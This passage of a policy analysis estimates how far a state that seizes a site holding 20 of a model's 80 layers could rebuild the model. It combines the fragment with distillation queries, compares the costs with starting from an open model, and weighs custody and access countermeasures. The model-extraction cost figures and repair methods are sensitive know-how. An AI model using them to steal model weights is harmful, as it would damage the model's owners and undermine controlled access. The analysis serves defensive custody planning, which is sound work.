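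The theorem's assumptions are far from the conditions of a real attack. It applies to a model of infinite depth with no feed-forward steps, but in the example model those steps hold about two thirds of each layer's weights. It also assumes that only one layer is missing and all the others are exact, and it treats training as a random draw of weights, however many queries the training uses. The host state would be missing 60 layers and would choose their weights specifically to keep the tokens distinct.

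A more basic problem is that the theorem cannot explain why the copy fails while the original works. In this simplified model, the intact original collapses in the same way for almost every input, because its own layers keep amplifying what the tokens have in common. One step of the proof also looks doubtful. It assumes that the average over all tokens doubles exactly at each layer, which would require the columns of A to sum to 1 as well as the rows, and attention guarantees this only for the rows. The evidence for a transition layer comes from the measurements rather than the theorem, and they depend on the same limited training as the rest of the study.

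Huang and colleagues propose a score called distillation difficulty to help owners choose what to shield without attacking every possible version. It is the model's average loss immediately after random layers have replaced the shielded ones, before any training. For four of the models, this score predicted the final result well, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.98 for the average over all benchmarks. For OPT-350M, the correlation was only about −0.33. The justification for the score relies on the assumption that training on a small dataset hardly changes the weights of a large model. That may be true of these attacks, in which the copies that started worst also finished worst, but it is wrong for an attacker with the resources for a long training run.

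### Withholding the most important components of each matrix

SLIP, whose safety test the previous section used, withholds parts of selected matrices instead of whole layers. Refael and colleagues choose the parts by singular value decomposition, here written as a sum of components,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. The secure server keeps the first few components and the insecure machine gets the sum of the rest.

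Refael and colleagues removed such components from LLaMA2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small. For some types of matrix, removing fewer than ten components from a single layer raised the perplexity from about 10 to several thousand, which makes the model useless. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, ten components amount to about 82,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the whole matrix. The share of the weights an attacker holds can therefore be a very poor guide to how well the exposed part works.

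It can also be a poor guide to how hard the model is to repair. Refael and colleagues show that if the server withholds only the largest component of a matrix, the attacker can calculate it from a few queries by solving linear equations. The fragment and queries together yield exact weights in this case, but the host state could not repeat this because it lacks 60 complete layers.

In a harder test, the researchers withheld more components from several layers of Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights. Every resulting version initially performed no better than a model with random weights. The researchers then tried to repair each one by training it for ten passes over the Alpaca instructions. Versions that exposed between 92 and 97.5 per cent of the model still performed poorly, while those that exposed more were easier to restore.

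The attackers in this test trained on a public dataset, not on answers from the complete Phi-2, so the seemingly good result for the owner covers only what the exposed part yields alone. They also used LoRA, a method that needs little compute because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. An attacker who trained all the weights on millions of the deployed model's answers might get much further. Jain and colleagues prove that the messages between the two machines reveal nothing more about the withheld part, provided that the receiving machine follows the protocol. Their proof does not address whether the exposed weights are safe to lose, and the published support for that is still mainly this repair test on one small model.

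## How much one site's share would save in compute and queries

In the experiments where attackers recovered most of a language model's ability, the owner had hidden only a small part of the model. Huang and colleagues successfully copied Llama2-70B when they lacked one of its 80 layers, whereas the host state lacks 60 layers. The host state would therefore be training a model more than repairing one, and the fragment's value would be the compute and queries it saves in that training.

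Nobody has measured this saving directly. The best substitute is compression research, in which developers remove part of a large model and train the rest until it works again.

### Small models cut out of large ones

*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas et al., 2024) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA produced its Minitron models this way. Its researchers ran about a thousand text samples through a 15-billion-weight model to see which layers, neurons and attention heads mattered most. They then removed the least important ones, which is called pruning, and trained the remaining model to reproduce the original's output probabilities.

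The pruned models had 8 and 4 billion weights, the smaller being 27 per cent of the original's size. Each needed 94 billion tokens of training. An earlier NVIDIA model of 8 billion weights, trained from scratch, had needed 3.8 trillion, or 40 times as many. That earlier model scored 54.7 per cent on the MMLU exam, compared with 63.8 for the pruned model of the same size and 66.6 for the original.

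The pruned model had two advantages, the kept weights and a teacher. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimQwen*, come closest to separating their effects. They cut one of Alibaba's Qwen mixture-of-experts models from 80 billion weights to 23 billion, 29 per cent of the original, and trained it on 120 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained a model of the same shape from random weights.

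| Starting weights | Training signal | Average over eight benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Ordinary text and the teacher's probabilities | 61.7 |
| Kept from the original | Ordinary text only | 70.0 |
| Kept from the original | Ordinary text and the teacher's probabilities | 73.5 |
| The complete original | – | 82.7 |

Starting from kept weights instead of random ones added nearly 12 points, and training on the teacher's output added 3.5 points to a model that started from kept weights. A model that started from kept weights and trained without the teacher's output scored 8 points higher than one that started from random weights and trained with it. If a seized fragment worked equally well, it would be more useful to the host state than its queries to the full model.

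The short training run probably exaggerates the difference, because 120 billion tokens are very few for training a model of 23 billion weights from random weights. In another run by Tang and colleagues, 400 billion tokens raised the average for the kept weights only to about 75. The randomly initialized model might have gained much more from extra training, but they did not test this.

### Whole layers and slices

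In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how the value of kept weights depends on their number and arrangement. They trained a model with the 32-layer architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens. They cut smaller models from it by keeping either a few whole layers or a narrow slice of every layer. They trained each small model on 50 billion tokens of ordinary text, without a teacher model, and compared it with a model of the same shape that started from random weights.

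| Size of the small model | Layers kept, when keeping whole layers | Gain over a random start (points) | Gain when keeping a slice of every layer (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 billion weights | 16 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| About 3 billion | 8 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| About 2 billion | 4 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 2 | −0.2 | 5.1 |

The second row matches the host state's share of a quarter, or 8 of 32 layers. The gain was only 1.2 points on a score of about 55. Each setting ran only once, so part of the gain could be chance.

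The last column is a reason for concern about plans to give each country a slice of every matrix. A slice of every layer can serve as a complete, narrower model, even though its holder can't run a full layer alone. In these tests, such a model was a much better starting point than a few whole layers, so slices may be less safe than layer blocks. But the tested slices contained the most important parts of each layer, and a country's slice might be less useful because the custody agreement would determine which one it got.

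The advantage in points shrinks as training continues. For the model with 16 kept layers, it fell from 10.9 points after 10 billion tokens to 0.8 after 500 billion. But keeping half of the layers still saved about half of the training. The model with kept layers had a loss of 2.46 after 250 billion tokens, while a model started from random weights needed 500 billion to reach 2.47.

A similar estimate for a quarter of the layers is rougher. After 50 billion tokens, the model that started with the kept layers had a loss of 2.77, compared with 2.82 for a random start. Xu and colleagues did not train this size for longer, but the progress of their 16-layer model is a rough guide to how fast a random start improves. At that model's rate between 30 and 50 billion tokens, a random start would need about 58 billion tokens in total to reach 2.77. At its slower rate between 50 and 250 billion, the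 random start would need about 86 billion. The eight kept layers therefore saved roughly 15 to 40 per cent of the training.

The same experiments cast doubt on the distillation difficulty score of Huang and colleagues, which relies on a damaged model's loss before any retraining. One of the sliced models was useless before retraining, with a perplexity of more than 36,000, but after retraining on 50 billion tokens its perplexity was about 9, close to that of the others. A damaged model's initial performance is therefore a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could make of it.

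### What a host state lacks

Compression researchers choose which parts of a model to keep, but the host state gets only what the site stored. Xu and colleagues tried removing every possible block of layers and chose the one whose removal did the least damage. Their small model always kept the token table and the output matrix, so text could pass all the way through it from the start. Tang and colleagues kept 36 of 48 layers and cut the model to 29 per cent of its original weights, mainly by narrowing the layers and halving the number of experts. The first 20 layers of the example model don't form a complete path from text to answer.

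The researchers also had the teacher on their own machines. They could feed it any text and read its probabilities at every position, whereas a customer usually gets only the generated text. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), a follow-up from NVIDIA, points out that earlier work of this kind also assumes access to the original training data. The host state might have some of that data if the seized site stored it.

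NVIDIA applied the method to Llama 3.1 without Meta's data, so it first trained the teacher further to suit the data it used instead. According to *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, this adjustment took about 100 billion tokens, slightly more than the 94 billion for the distillation. A host state could not adjust the deployed model unless its owners sold a fine-tuning service.

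Distillation does not always help, even when the teacher is fully available. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) reports a small test in which distillation made a plainly pruned model worse in every run but improved one whose remaining weights the researchers had first adjusted to make up for the missing ones. Querying the teacher at every step also halved training speed. The test used only 30 million tokens, so it is weak evidence about long training runs, but a host state with badly fitting layers might have the same problem early in training.

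Pruning also has a different goal, since a pruned model is meant to be smaller than its teacher and is usually somewhat worse. A host state that wants the full ability of the example model has to replace the missing 60 layers, or at least most of what they do. It could fill the gap with copies of the layers it has. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar method for a large Chinese model, whose developers trained a 14-layer model and stacked two copies of it to start the 28-layer version. Unlike the host state's layers, those 14 layers were a complete model that already turned text into predictions.

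Damaged weights are much easier to repair than missing ones. Brown and colleagues compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights so heavily that every weight became imprecise, then trained it on about 1 billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of its original training. It recovered nearly its full MMLU score, while a model with random weights, given the same training, still scored at chance. This shows how valuable even imprecise weights are, but the experiment started with an imprecise version of every weight, whereas the host state has exact values for a quarter of the full model's weights and none for the rest.

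### Hidden states as additional targets

An operator that still helps serve the deployed model could train its substitute layers on recorded hidden states, which should be faster than training on the model's answers alone. Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) tested a version of this idea at Google DeepMind in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*.

The teacher had 3.4 billion weights. The students had either 123 million or 735 million, which started at random values. Some students learned only from the teacher's output probabilities. Others also learned to match the teacher's middle layer, which required a small trained converter because the students' hidden states were shorter than the teacher's. All methods got the same amount of compute, and the longest runs covered 168 billion tokens.

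Matching the middle layer did not consistently improve benchmark results. Students that matched it first and then learned from the outputs had a slightly lower loss, 2.607 compared with 2.609 for the larger student. Guigon and colleagues think earlier studies found bigger gains partly because they had not tuned the ordinary method as carefully.

This suggests that hidden states are worth little more than good output probabilities to a host state that trains a new model in its own coordinates. It is weaker evidence about a state that wants to connect a substitute to seized layers, because the substitute's whole task is then to match the hidden states at the boundary. Huang and colleagues' attempt to train replacement layers this way is closer to that second case. It failed, though their training method may have been at fault.

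The study also shows that a teacher adds little to a long training run. The larger student reached a loss of 2.639 on ordinary text alone and 2.609 with the teacher's probabilities. The teacher's loss was 2.397, so distillation closed about an eighth of the gap between student and teacher.

### A compute budget for the example model

Let F be the compute that trained the example model. A common approximation is six operations per weight per token. For 70 billion weights and an assumed 15 trillion training tokens,

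F = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

If a processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, F is about 4.4 million processor-hours, or $9 million. A frontier model might cost a hundred times as much.

The low estimate of what the host state still needs assumes that the missing 60 layers recover as quickly as NVIDIA's pruned models. A fortieth of the original tokens (375 billion, or 0.025F) would then be enough.

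The high estimate assumes that the missing layers need all 15 trillion tokens again. The fragment still saves some work, because the state can freeze the seized layers. The six operations per weight consist of two to process the token, two to pass the error back to the layer below and two to work out the weight's own correction. Frozen bottom layers need only the first two, since nothing below them has to learn. The total per weight, averaged over the model, is then

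0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5

or 0.83F. Frozen layers at the top or in the middle also have to pass errors back to the substitutes below them, so the average is 5.5 operations, or 0.92F.

| Assumption about the missing 60 layers | Training tokens | Compute still needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They recover as fast as NVIDIA's pruned models | 375 billion | 0.025F |
| The fragment saves as much as 8 of 32 layers did for Xu and colleagues | 9 to 13 trillion | 0.6F to 0.85F |
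| They need all the original training, with the bottom block frozen | 15 trillion | 0.83F |
| They need all the original training, with a middle or top block frozen | 15 trillion | 0.92F |

The highest figure is 37 times the lowest. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of tokens needed to train the missing layers, while the position of the frozen block changes the result by only a tenth. The upper half of the range seems more likely for a layer block, because the low estimate comes from damaged but complete models that only had to adjust. The estimate from Xu and colleagues is based on the right share of layers, but even in that experiment the researchers could choose which layers to keep.

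Freezing may also lose more than it saves, as it did for the attackers in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. If the state trains all the layers instead, each token takes the full six operations per parameter, and the fragment helps only if it reduces the number of tokens needed.

### The price of the queries

At $20 per million output tokens, 1 trillion tokens cost $20 million. Generating them over a year would require about 32,000 tokens a second. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, the state would have to send 2.7 million requests every day for a year, which is close to the highest daily rate that Anthropic has reported for any campaign.

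| Output tokens | Price at $20 per million | Average rate over a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 billion | $200,000 | About 300 a second |
| 150 billion | $3 million | About 4,800 a second |
| 1 trillion | $20 million | About 32,000 a second |
| 15 trillion | $300 million | About 480,000 a second |

For the example model, a trillion tokens of answers would cost more than twice as much as the original training run. If the model had cost a hundred times as much to train, the same tokens would cost about 2 per cent as much as training. A fragment that saves compute is therefore most valuable when the model is very expensive, while for a modest model it matters more to save queries.

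The number of missing bits sets a minimum on the tokens needed for an exact copy. The missing 52.5 billion weights take up 840 billion bits at two bytes each, and a text-only answer carries at most 15 bits per token. The state would therefore need at least 56 billion tokens, compared with 75 billion if it had no fragment. Most tokens are fairly predictable and carry far fewer bits, and no known method recovers weights from answers this efficiently. A copy that only behaves like the original does not need every bit, so neither figure predicts what a real campaign would require.

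Few of the training tokens need to come from the deployed model. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues and Guigon and colleagues, training on ordinary text produced most of the gain, and the teacher model improved the result further. A host state could train its substitute layers mainly on public text and use queries for the skills it most wanted, so on the high estimate it would have no reason to buy 15 trillion tokens for $300 million.

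A fragment would then save fewer queries than one might expect, because the state would need this last stage with or without it. The saving could be larger if the original layers already contain part of those skills. The comparison by Tang and colleagues suggests this for well-chosen weights, but no study has varied the number of queries while holding a quarter of a language model's layers fixed.

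The student model learns more from each query if the service returns probabilities, but it does not need all of them. Guigon and colleagues stored only the 128 highest scores for each token and cite earlier work that found the exact number makes little difference. A consortium could therefore withhold full logits from a partner to protect the output matrix and still provide nearly everything distillation needs.

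### Starting from an open model instead

All these savings are relative to starting from random weights, but any sensible state would start from a complete open-weight model instead. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a better starting point, such as a smaller pretrained model, could change which of their pruned models keep an advantage. None of the compression studies compared their savings with such a starting point.

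The total cost of either route is

C = f · F + p · q

where f is the fraction of the original compute still needed, p is the price per token and q is the number of tokens bought. Suppose the state buys 150 billion tokens, about as many as the largest reported campaign may have collected. If its open model is as large as the example model and trains on them once, f is 0.01.

| Route | Compute | Queries | Total |
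| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open model | $0.1 million | $3 million | $3.1 million |
| Fragment, low estimate | $0.2 million | $3 million | $3.2 million |
| Fragment, high estimate | $8 million | $3 million | $11 million |

Even on the low estimate, starting from the fragment is no cheaper than starting from an open model. The fragment is useful only if it produces a better copy or if no open model is good enough at the time.

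Timing makes this condition hard to meet. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A host state that waits four months can expect to download a model about as capable as today's best. If the consortium trained its model in three months on four equal sites, the training would take one site 12 months. A host state with only the machines it seized would then need 12f months to finish its copy, which is nine days on the low estimate and 10 or 11 months on the high one. The copy would be ready before open models catch up only if f is below one third.

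The threshold changes with the state's circumstances. With four times as many machines, the work would take less than three months even on the high estimate. If open developers stopped publishing their best models and the lag grew to a year, one seized site would be enough on any of these estimates. But if the consortium's model is already two months behind the best closed ones when it is released, the state has only two months, and f must be below one sixth. The four-month lag is also a general figure, and open models may be further behind in a particular field that interests the state.

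A fragment is most likely to beat an open model when the consortium built its own model on that open model. The open model's layers can then fill the gaps with little or no conversion, as public layers did for Zhang and colleagues. The state would be comparing the open model alone with the same model containing 20 layers the consortium trained privately. A consortium that trains from scratch avoids this problem but pays for the whole training run itself.

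The fragment may also be more useful to a state that wants to study the deployed model's weaknesses, because an ordinary distilled model is a poor substitute for that purpose. A copy built around 20 original layers might share some of those weaknesses, but no experiment has tested whether they remain when the other 60 layers are new.

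## When the fragment is older than the deployed model

So far we have assumed that the seized layers are identical to those in the deployed model, but they would be older, because the partners went on training after the seizure. If the state holds old bottom layers, it can calculate only approximate boundary states. With old top layers, it passes its corrections back through slightly wrong weights.

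How much the fragment's age matters depends on which stages of training came after the seizure. Pretraining on trillions of tokens of general text uses most of the compute. Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter stage on selected material such as worked mathematics. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning follows. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced.

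### How far the weights move

A common measure of the distance between two versions of a weight matrix is

δ = ‖W_new − W_old‖ / ‖W_old‖

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If nothing changed, δ is 0. Two unrelated random matrices of equal size and scale are about 1.4 apart.

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) measured this distance for two models of 8 billion weights. They gave each model about 27 billion tokens of mid-training and then applied reinforcement learning. They compared the hidden states before and after each stage, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry.

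| Stage | Model | Relative change in weights (δ) | Lowest hidden-state similarity in any layer, on mathematics problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-training | Granite-3.3 | 0.175 | About 0.63 |
| Mid-training | Nemotron-H | 0.112 | About 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning | Granite-3.3 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nemotron-H | 0.0003 | 0.9993 |

Mid-training moved the weights several hundred times as far as reinforcement learning did. The feed-forward matrices, which hold most of the weights in a layer, moved further than the average, by about 0.33 in Granite and 0.29 in Nemotron-H. A fragment copied just before reinforcement learning would therefore almost match the deployed model, while one copied before mid-training would differ noticeably.

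Other measurements of reinforcement learning also find small distances. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives about 0.001 for a model of 14 billion weights. Findings vary more on how many weights change at all. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that typically 30 per cent or less changed, whereas *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that about 98 per cent did. The count depends on how a change is defined. It also depends on the learning rate and the number format, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), because rounding to 16 bits erases very small updates. The distance is a better guide than the count to how out of date a fragment is.

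Knowing how far the weights had moved would not tell the host state the direction. Runwal and colleagues trained Granite on two mixtures of data, one with science texts and one without. Both moved the weights about equally far, but the similarity between the two changes was 0.52, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The state therefore could not update its layers by guessing how long the partners had trained.

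The largest gap in the evidence concerns pretraining. If the partners still had half of the example model's 15 trillion tokens left to train on at the seizure, the deployed model learned from 7.5 trillion tokens that the fragment did not, nearly 280 times as many as in the mid-training experiments. Published measurements of weight distance over that much training are hard to find, so the best evidence comes from experiments that average the weights of two checkpoints (saved versions of a model).

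*Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) reports results from averaging all 55 pairs of 11 checkpoints of the Chinese model Baichuan2. The average of the checkpoints at 1,980 and 2,200 billion tokens scored 56.65 per cent on a Chinese exam, compared with 54.98 for the later checkpoint alone. Averages of distant checkpoints did much worse, and two pairs of neighbours from early in training did not benefit either. *Extra-Merge* (2026) likewise found that the midpoint between neighbouring checkpoints had a lower loss than either checkpoint. Late checkpoints of one run therefore seem close enough to be compatible, but they become less compatible the further apart they are.

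### Why checkpoints of one run stay compatible

Researchers call two models linearly mode-connected if the loss stays low for every mixture

W(α) = (1 − α) · W_A + α · W_B

with α between 0 and 1. Two models trained separately usually fail this test, because they do similar work with differently arranged neurons. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), the test typically succeeds only if the models share the early part of their training or someone first rearranges the neurons of one to match the other.

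Runwal and colleagues mixed weights in this way along the path from the base model through mid-training to reinforcement learning. Granite's success rate on 200 mathematics problems rose from 17 per cent to 76 and then to 80, with no sharp drop in between. Llama 3.1's success rate rose similarly from a much lower start.

The fragment therefore probably keeps much of its advantage over layers from an open model, since it was once part of the same network as the layers the state lacks. This applies only if the owners don't change the model's internal coordinates. In the scheme of Long and colleagues, the owners deliberately change them so that blocks copied at different times no longer fit together.

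### Joining layers from different checkpoints

Averaging requires two complete sets of weights. Model stitching, which builds one model from the layers of two checkpoints, is closer to the host state's problem. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), a study of speech models, writes such a hybrid as

[M⁽⁰⁾ layers 1 to n; M⁽ᵗ⁾ layers n + 1 to L]

where M⁽⁰⁾ is the old model, M⁽ᵗ⁾ is the same model after t further training steps, and L is the number of layers. In the example model, n = 20 corresponds to a seizure of the first site.

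After ordinary fine-tuning, the hybrids work well. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2, an open model. In the 13-billion-weight model, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 percentage points, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.2, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. This is a lenient test, because MMLU mostly measures knowledge from pretraining, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the tiny effects to how similar the two versions were.

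A hybrid can do far worse on a recently learned skill. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) took a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason on answers from DeepSeek's R1 and replaced its layers with the original Llama's, a few at a time. Accuracy fell by up to 40 percentage points after the first few replacements, then gradually approached the original Llama's level.

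It is hard to say which layers go out of date fastest. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the weights most in the top layers, which suggests that a bottom fragment stays accurate for longer. But the Llama experiment showed that a small change in the bottom layers can matter a great deal. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) also used stitching to find where post-training had changed two models' judgements. The early layers were responsible for the change when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and the middle layers were responsible when they judged whether negated statements were true.

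In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 32-billion-weight model to write programs, one with strict tests of speed and the other with loose ones. Swapping the middle half of the layers between the copies transferred nearly all of the difference in behaviour.

In all these experiments, the layers around the swapped ones were already trained. The host state doesn't have those layers and trains its own substitutes, which can adapt to the old fragment. A poor fit between old and new layers is therefore less of a problem for the state than these hybrids suggest. Its larger problem is that the old layers lack whatever the model learned later. None of these experiments combined layers from halfway through pretraining with a fully post-trained model, so the effect of using a fragment that old is unknown.

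### Updating the old layers with queries

The simplest way to use an old fragment is to treat its weights as starting values. The state would first keep them fixed while it trained the missing layers around them, because errors from untrained layers could otherwise ruin the old weights. Once the combined model wrote sensible text, the state would continue training all the layers on the deployed model's answers.

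Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that an approximately correct encoder still helped attackers, and Wei and colleagues found that attackers gained from unfreezing even correct weights. There is an even stronger reason to unfreeze the weights of an old fragment, so the compute estimates that assume permanently frozen layers are the least realistic for this case.

The updated layers would not become exact copies of the deployed ones, because training would fit them to the substitute layers. The state would get a model that behaved more like the deployed one, but it could no longer say that a quarter of the weights were original.

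### What only the queries can supply

A fragment from before a training stage contains nothing that the stage taught. One seized partway through pretraining lacks facts from later training data, the habit of following instructions, the rules on what to refuse, and everything from reinforcement learning. The state must get these from the deployed model's answers or do the training itself.

A small change in a model's weights can greatly change its skill. The reinforcement learning that moved Nemotron-H's weights by 0.0003 also raised its success rate on mathematics problems from 62 to 83 per cent. A state that seized the model a day before that stage would have a clearly weaker system, even though its weights would be nearly identical to those of the trained model.

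The state could run its own reinforcement learning in fields where a computer can check the answers, but an early fragment is a poor basis for it. When Runwal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, most improved little, and their scores on a hard mathematics competition stayed near zero. When the models had mid-training first, their average over six reasoning tests rose from under 12 to between 29 and 42. After reinforcement learning, the Granite model scored 53 per cent on difficult science questions if its mid-training had included science, and 36 per cent if it had not.

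These results suggest that the end of mid-training is an important date for a custody scheme. A fragment copied after that date comes from a model that is ready for reinforcement learning. If the state copied the fragment earlier, it would also have to do the equivalent of mid-training, either on public data or on the deployed model's reasoning, if it can see any.

### Subliminal learning

A shared origin might make queries more effective than ordinary distillation would suggest. In 2025, Cloud and co-authors reported that a student model can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up, in which a model instructed to love cats, for example, continues lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes starts to name the cat as its favourite animal.

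They showed the effect more cleanly with a small network that reads handwritten digits, an experiment that *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains. The teacher network has one set of outputs for the digits and a second set that nobody trains. Training the first set still changes the second, because both depend on the same layers. A student network with the same initial weights learns to copy only the second set, on images of random noise, and still gains some ability to recognise digits.

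Cloud and co-authors also proved a theorem about such students. A simplified version follows from a short calculation. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that shows how the outputs for some input respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by J·Δ_T. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights change by

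Δ_S = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ_T

where η is the step size, a positive number. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η · ‖J · Δ_T‖²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the input was. If this held for a seized fragment, even harmless answers from the deployed model would pull the old layers towards their current values.

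Cloud and co-authors found that the effect mostly failed to appear when the teacher and student had different base models. One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), is that the same internal structures must link a trait to the numbers in both models, and separately trained networks do not develop matching structures.

Newer results weaken this claim. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small Pythia models on number lists from teacher models with a favourite animal. They then counted the students that gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

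| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control (per cent) | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same finished base model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47 | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data only | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

A shared origin is therefore unnecessary, but in Pythia it makes the effect much stronger. The advantage was less clear in a second family of models. It also disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities rather than its text, although much of that transfer was ordinary distillation. Removing the names of animals from the comparison sharply reduced the effect.

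Tang, Anand and Paulo also paired teachers and students from different points in one pretraining run, which resembles pairing an old fragment with a newer deployed model. Students from later checkpoints generally learned more from the same teacher. When training used probabilities, a student from step 2,000 of 143,000 learned almost nothing from late teachers, but students from step 8,000 onwards did. However, these students were all complete models, and the trait they learned was a preference for an animal, which is much simpler than programming or reasoning.

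### Why the theorem does not cover a fragment

Only the fragment in the host state's copy shares its origin with the deployed model. The theorem assumes that teacher and student differ only by the teacher's small change, but here 60 of the 80 layers also differ.

If the state doesn't know the missing weights, training can move an old fragment further from its deployed values, as a model with two weights shows. The model multiplies its input by a, the fragment, and then by b, the missing part. Both were 1 when the fragment was seized, and later training raised a to 1.2, so the deployed model turns an input of 1 into 1.2. A student with both old weights outputs 1 for the same input, which is too low, so training raises its a towards 1.2, as the theorem predicts. But if the state doesn't know b and substitutes 1.5, its student outputs 1.5, which is too high, so training lowers a, away from 1.2.

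The updates may improve once the substitute is nearly right. With a substitute of 1.1, the copy outputs 1.1 and training raises a again. In a real model, the old layers might start moving towards the deployed ones late in training, when most of the remaining error comes from their age. But the theorem covers one small step from a shared starting point, and the deployed model may have taken hundreds of thousands of steps since the seizure.

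No published experiment seems to have tested subliminal learning in a student that shares only some of its layers with the teacher. A first test would need only a small open model with published checkpoints. Researchers could keep a quarter of an early checkpoint's layers and train new layers around them on a late checkpoint's answers. They could then compare this student with one built the same way around a quarter of an unrelated model's layers.

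## Custody and access rules that reduce what the combination yields

The partners decide where each layer sits, what queries return and how to respond to a seizure, so they control much of what a host state could gain. Some measures make the fragment less useful, some restrict the queries, and others make the two harder to combine.

| Measure | What it weakens | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returning only text | Queries, especially for a state with the top layers | Users lose the probabilities |
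| Limiting volume | Queries | Heavy users get less, above all software agents |
| Cutting off the host state | Queries, mainly the richest kinds | Ordinary users in that state lose the service |
| Delaying or retiring the model | Queries | Lost income, or a whole training run |
| Keeping both ends of the model at a separate site | The combination | Slower answers |
| Private training in separate slices (TEESlice) | The fragment | The partners must be willing to lose the base model |
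| Changing coordinates | Fragments copied at different times | Slower serving, harder recovery from backups |
| Masking the weights | The fragment, if the mask holds | Extra work in secure hardware |

### What the service returns

If the service returns only text, a host state with the top layers loses the most, while one with the bottom layers can still calculate the hidden states at the boundary of its layers. This rule does not affect the hidden states that a site receives because it is still helping to serve the model.

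Withholding probabilities also affects legitimate users. Customers use them to judge how sure the model is of an answer, and outside testers use them to detect small changes in its behaviour. The owners could compromise by returning a few probabilities while refusing full logits and adjustable scores, much as commercial services have done since 2024. Twenty probabilities are far too few to reveal a hidden state, but they still make it more efficient to copy the model's behaviour through distillation.

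A different rule could target the bottom layers by having the owners put a secret text before each prompt and change it often. This would make the state's boundary states slightly wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the effect may be small, since the state could train its substitute layers to tolerate such errors. The extra tokens would also make every answer more expensive.

### Limits on volume

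A limit on each account is weak protection. If each account could receive 1 million output tokens a day, a network of 25,000 accounts, about as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators, could still collect 150 billion in six days. A limit on each verified organisation would be harder to avoid, but customers would have to prove who they are, and ordinary businesses that make heavy use of software agents would also reach it.

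Limiting the number of queries could make the seized fragment more important. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, kept layers helped most early in training. If answers from the deployed model work like other training data, a state with few of them would depend more on what the seized layers already contain. The limit would then make the copy worse, but having the fragment would make a bigger difference.

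### Cutting off a member state

The founding agreement probably gives a host state in the consortium a right of access to the model, which may include full logits or fine-tuning for its safety testers. Unless the agreement suspends this right automatically after a seizure, the state can keep sending queries while the partners argue. It might call the seizure a safety inspection or an emergency measure. At 3 million exchanges a day, roughly the peak that Anthropic reported for Alibaba, and 1,000 tokens per exchange, the state would collect about 90 billion tokens in a month.

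An automatic trigger, such as losing contact with the site's monitoring equipment, would be faster than a vote. A power failure or a damaged cable could also set it off, so the partners would need a quick way to restore access. No trigger helps against covert copying, because the partners don't know that anything has happened. Offering the richest access only at a supervised facility outside the member's territory is safer in that case, because testers can run any procedure there but take home only their results. Members would then have to trust whoever runs the facility.

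The state could also get access through third countries, using resellers, companies registered abroad or a friendly government with its own right of access. The partners can forbid members to pass on their access and can look for signs of distillation. But the campaigns Anthropic reported suggest that determined buyers can still get large amounts of text. Full logits would be much harder to get this way if only a few identified testers could see them. Cutting off the official account therefore mainly removes the most informative kinds of access, such as full logits.

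Cutting off ordinary users in the host state who only receive text mostly harms hospitals, firms and universities that had nothing to do with the seizure. The prospect of that harm might deter a government from seizing the site, but the partners gain little from cutting off these users after a seizure.

### Delaying or retiring the model

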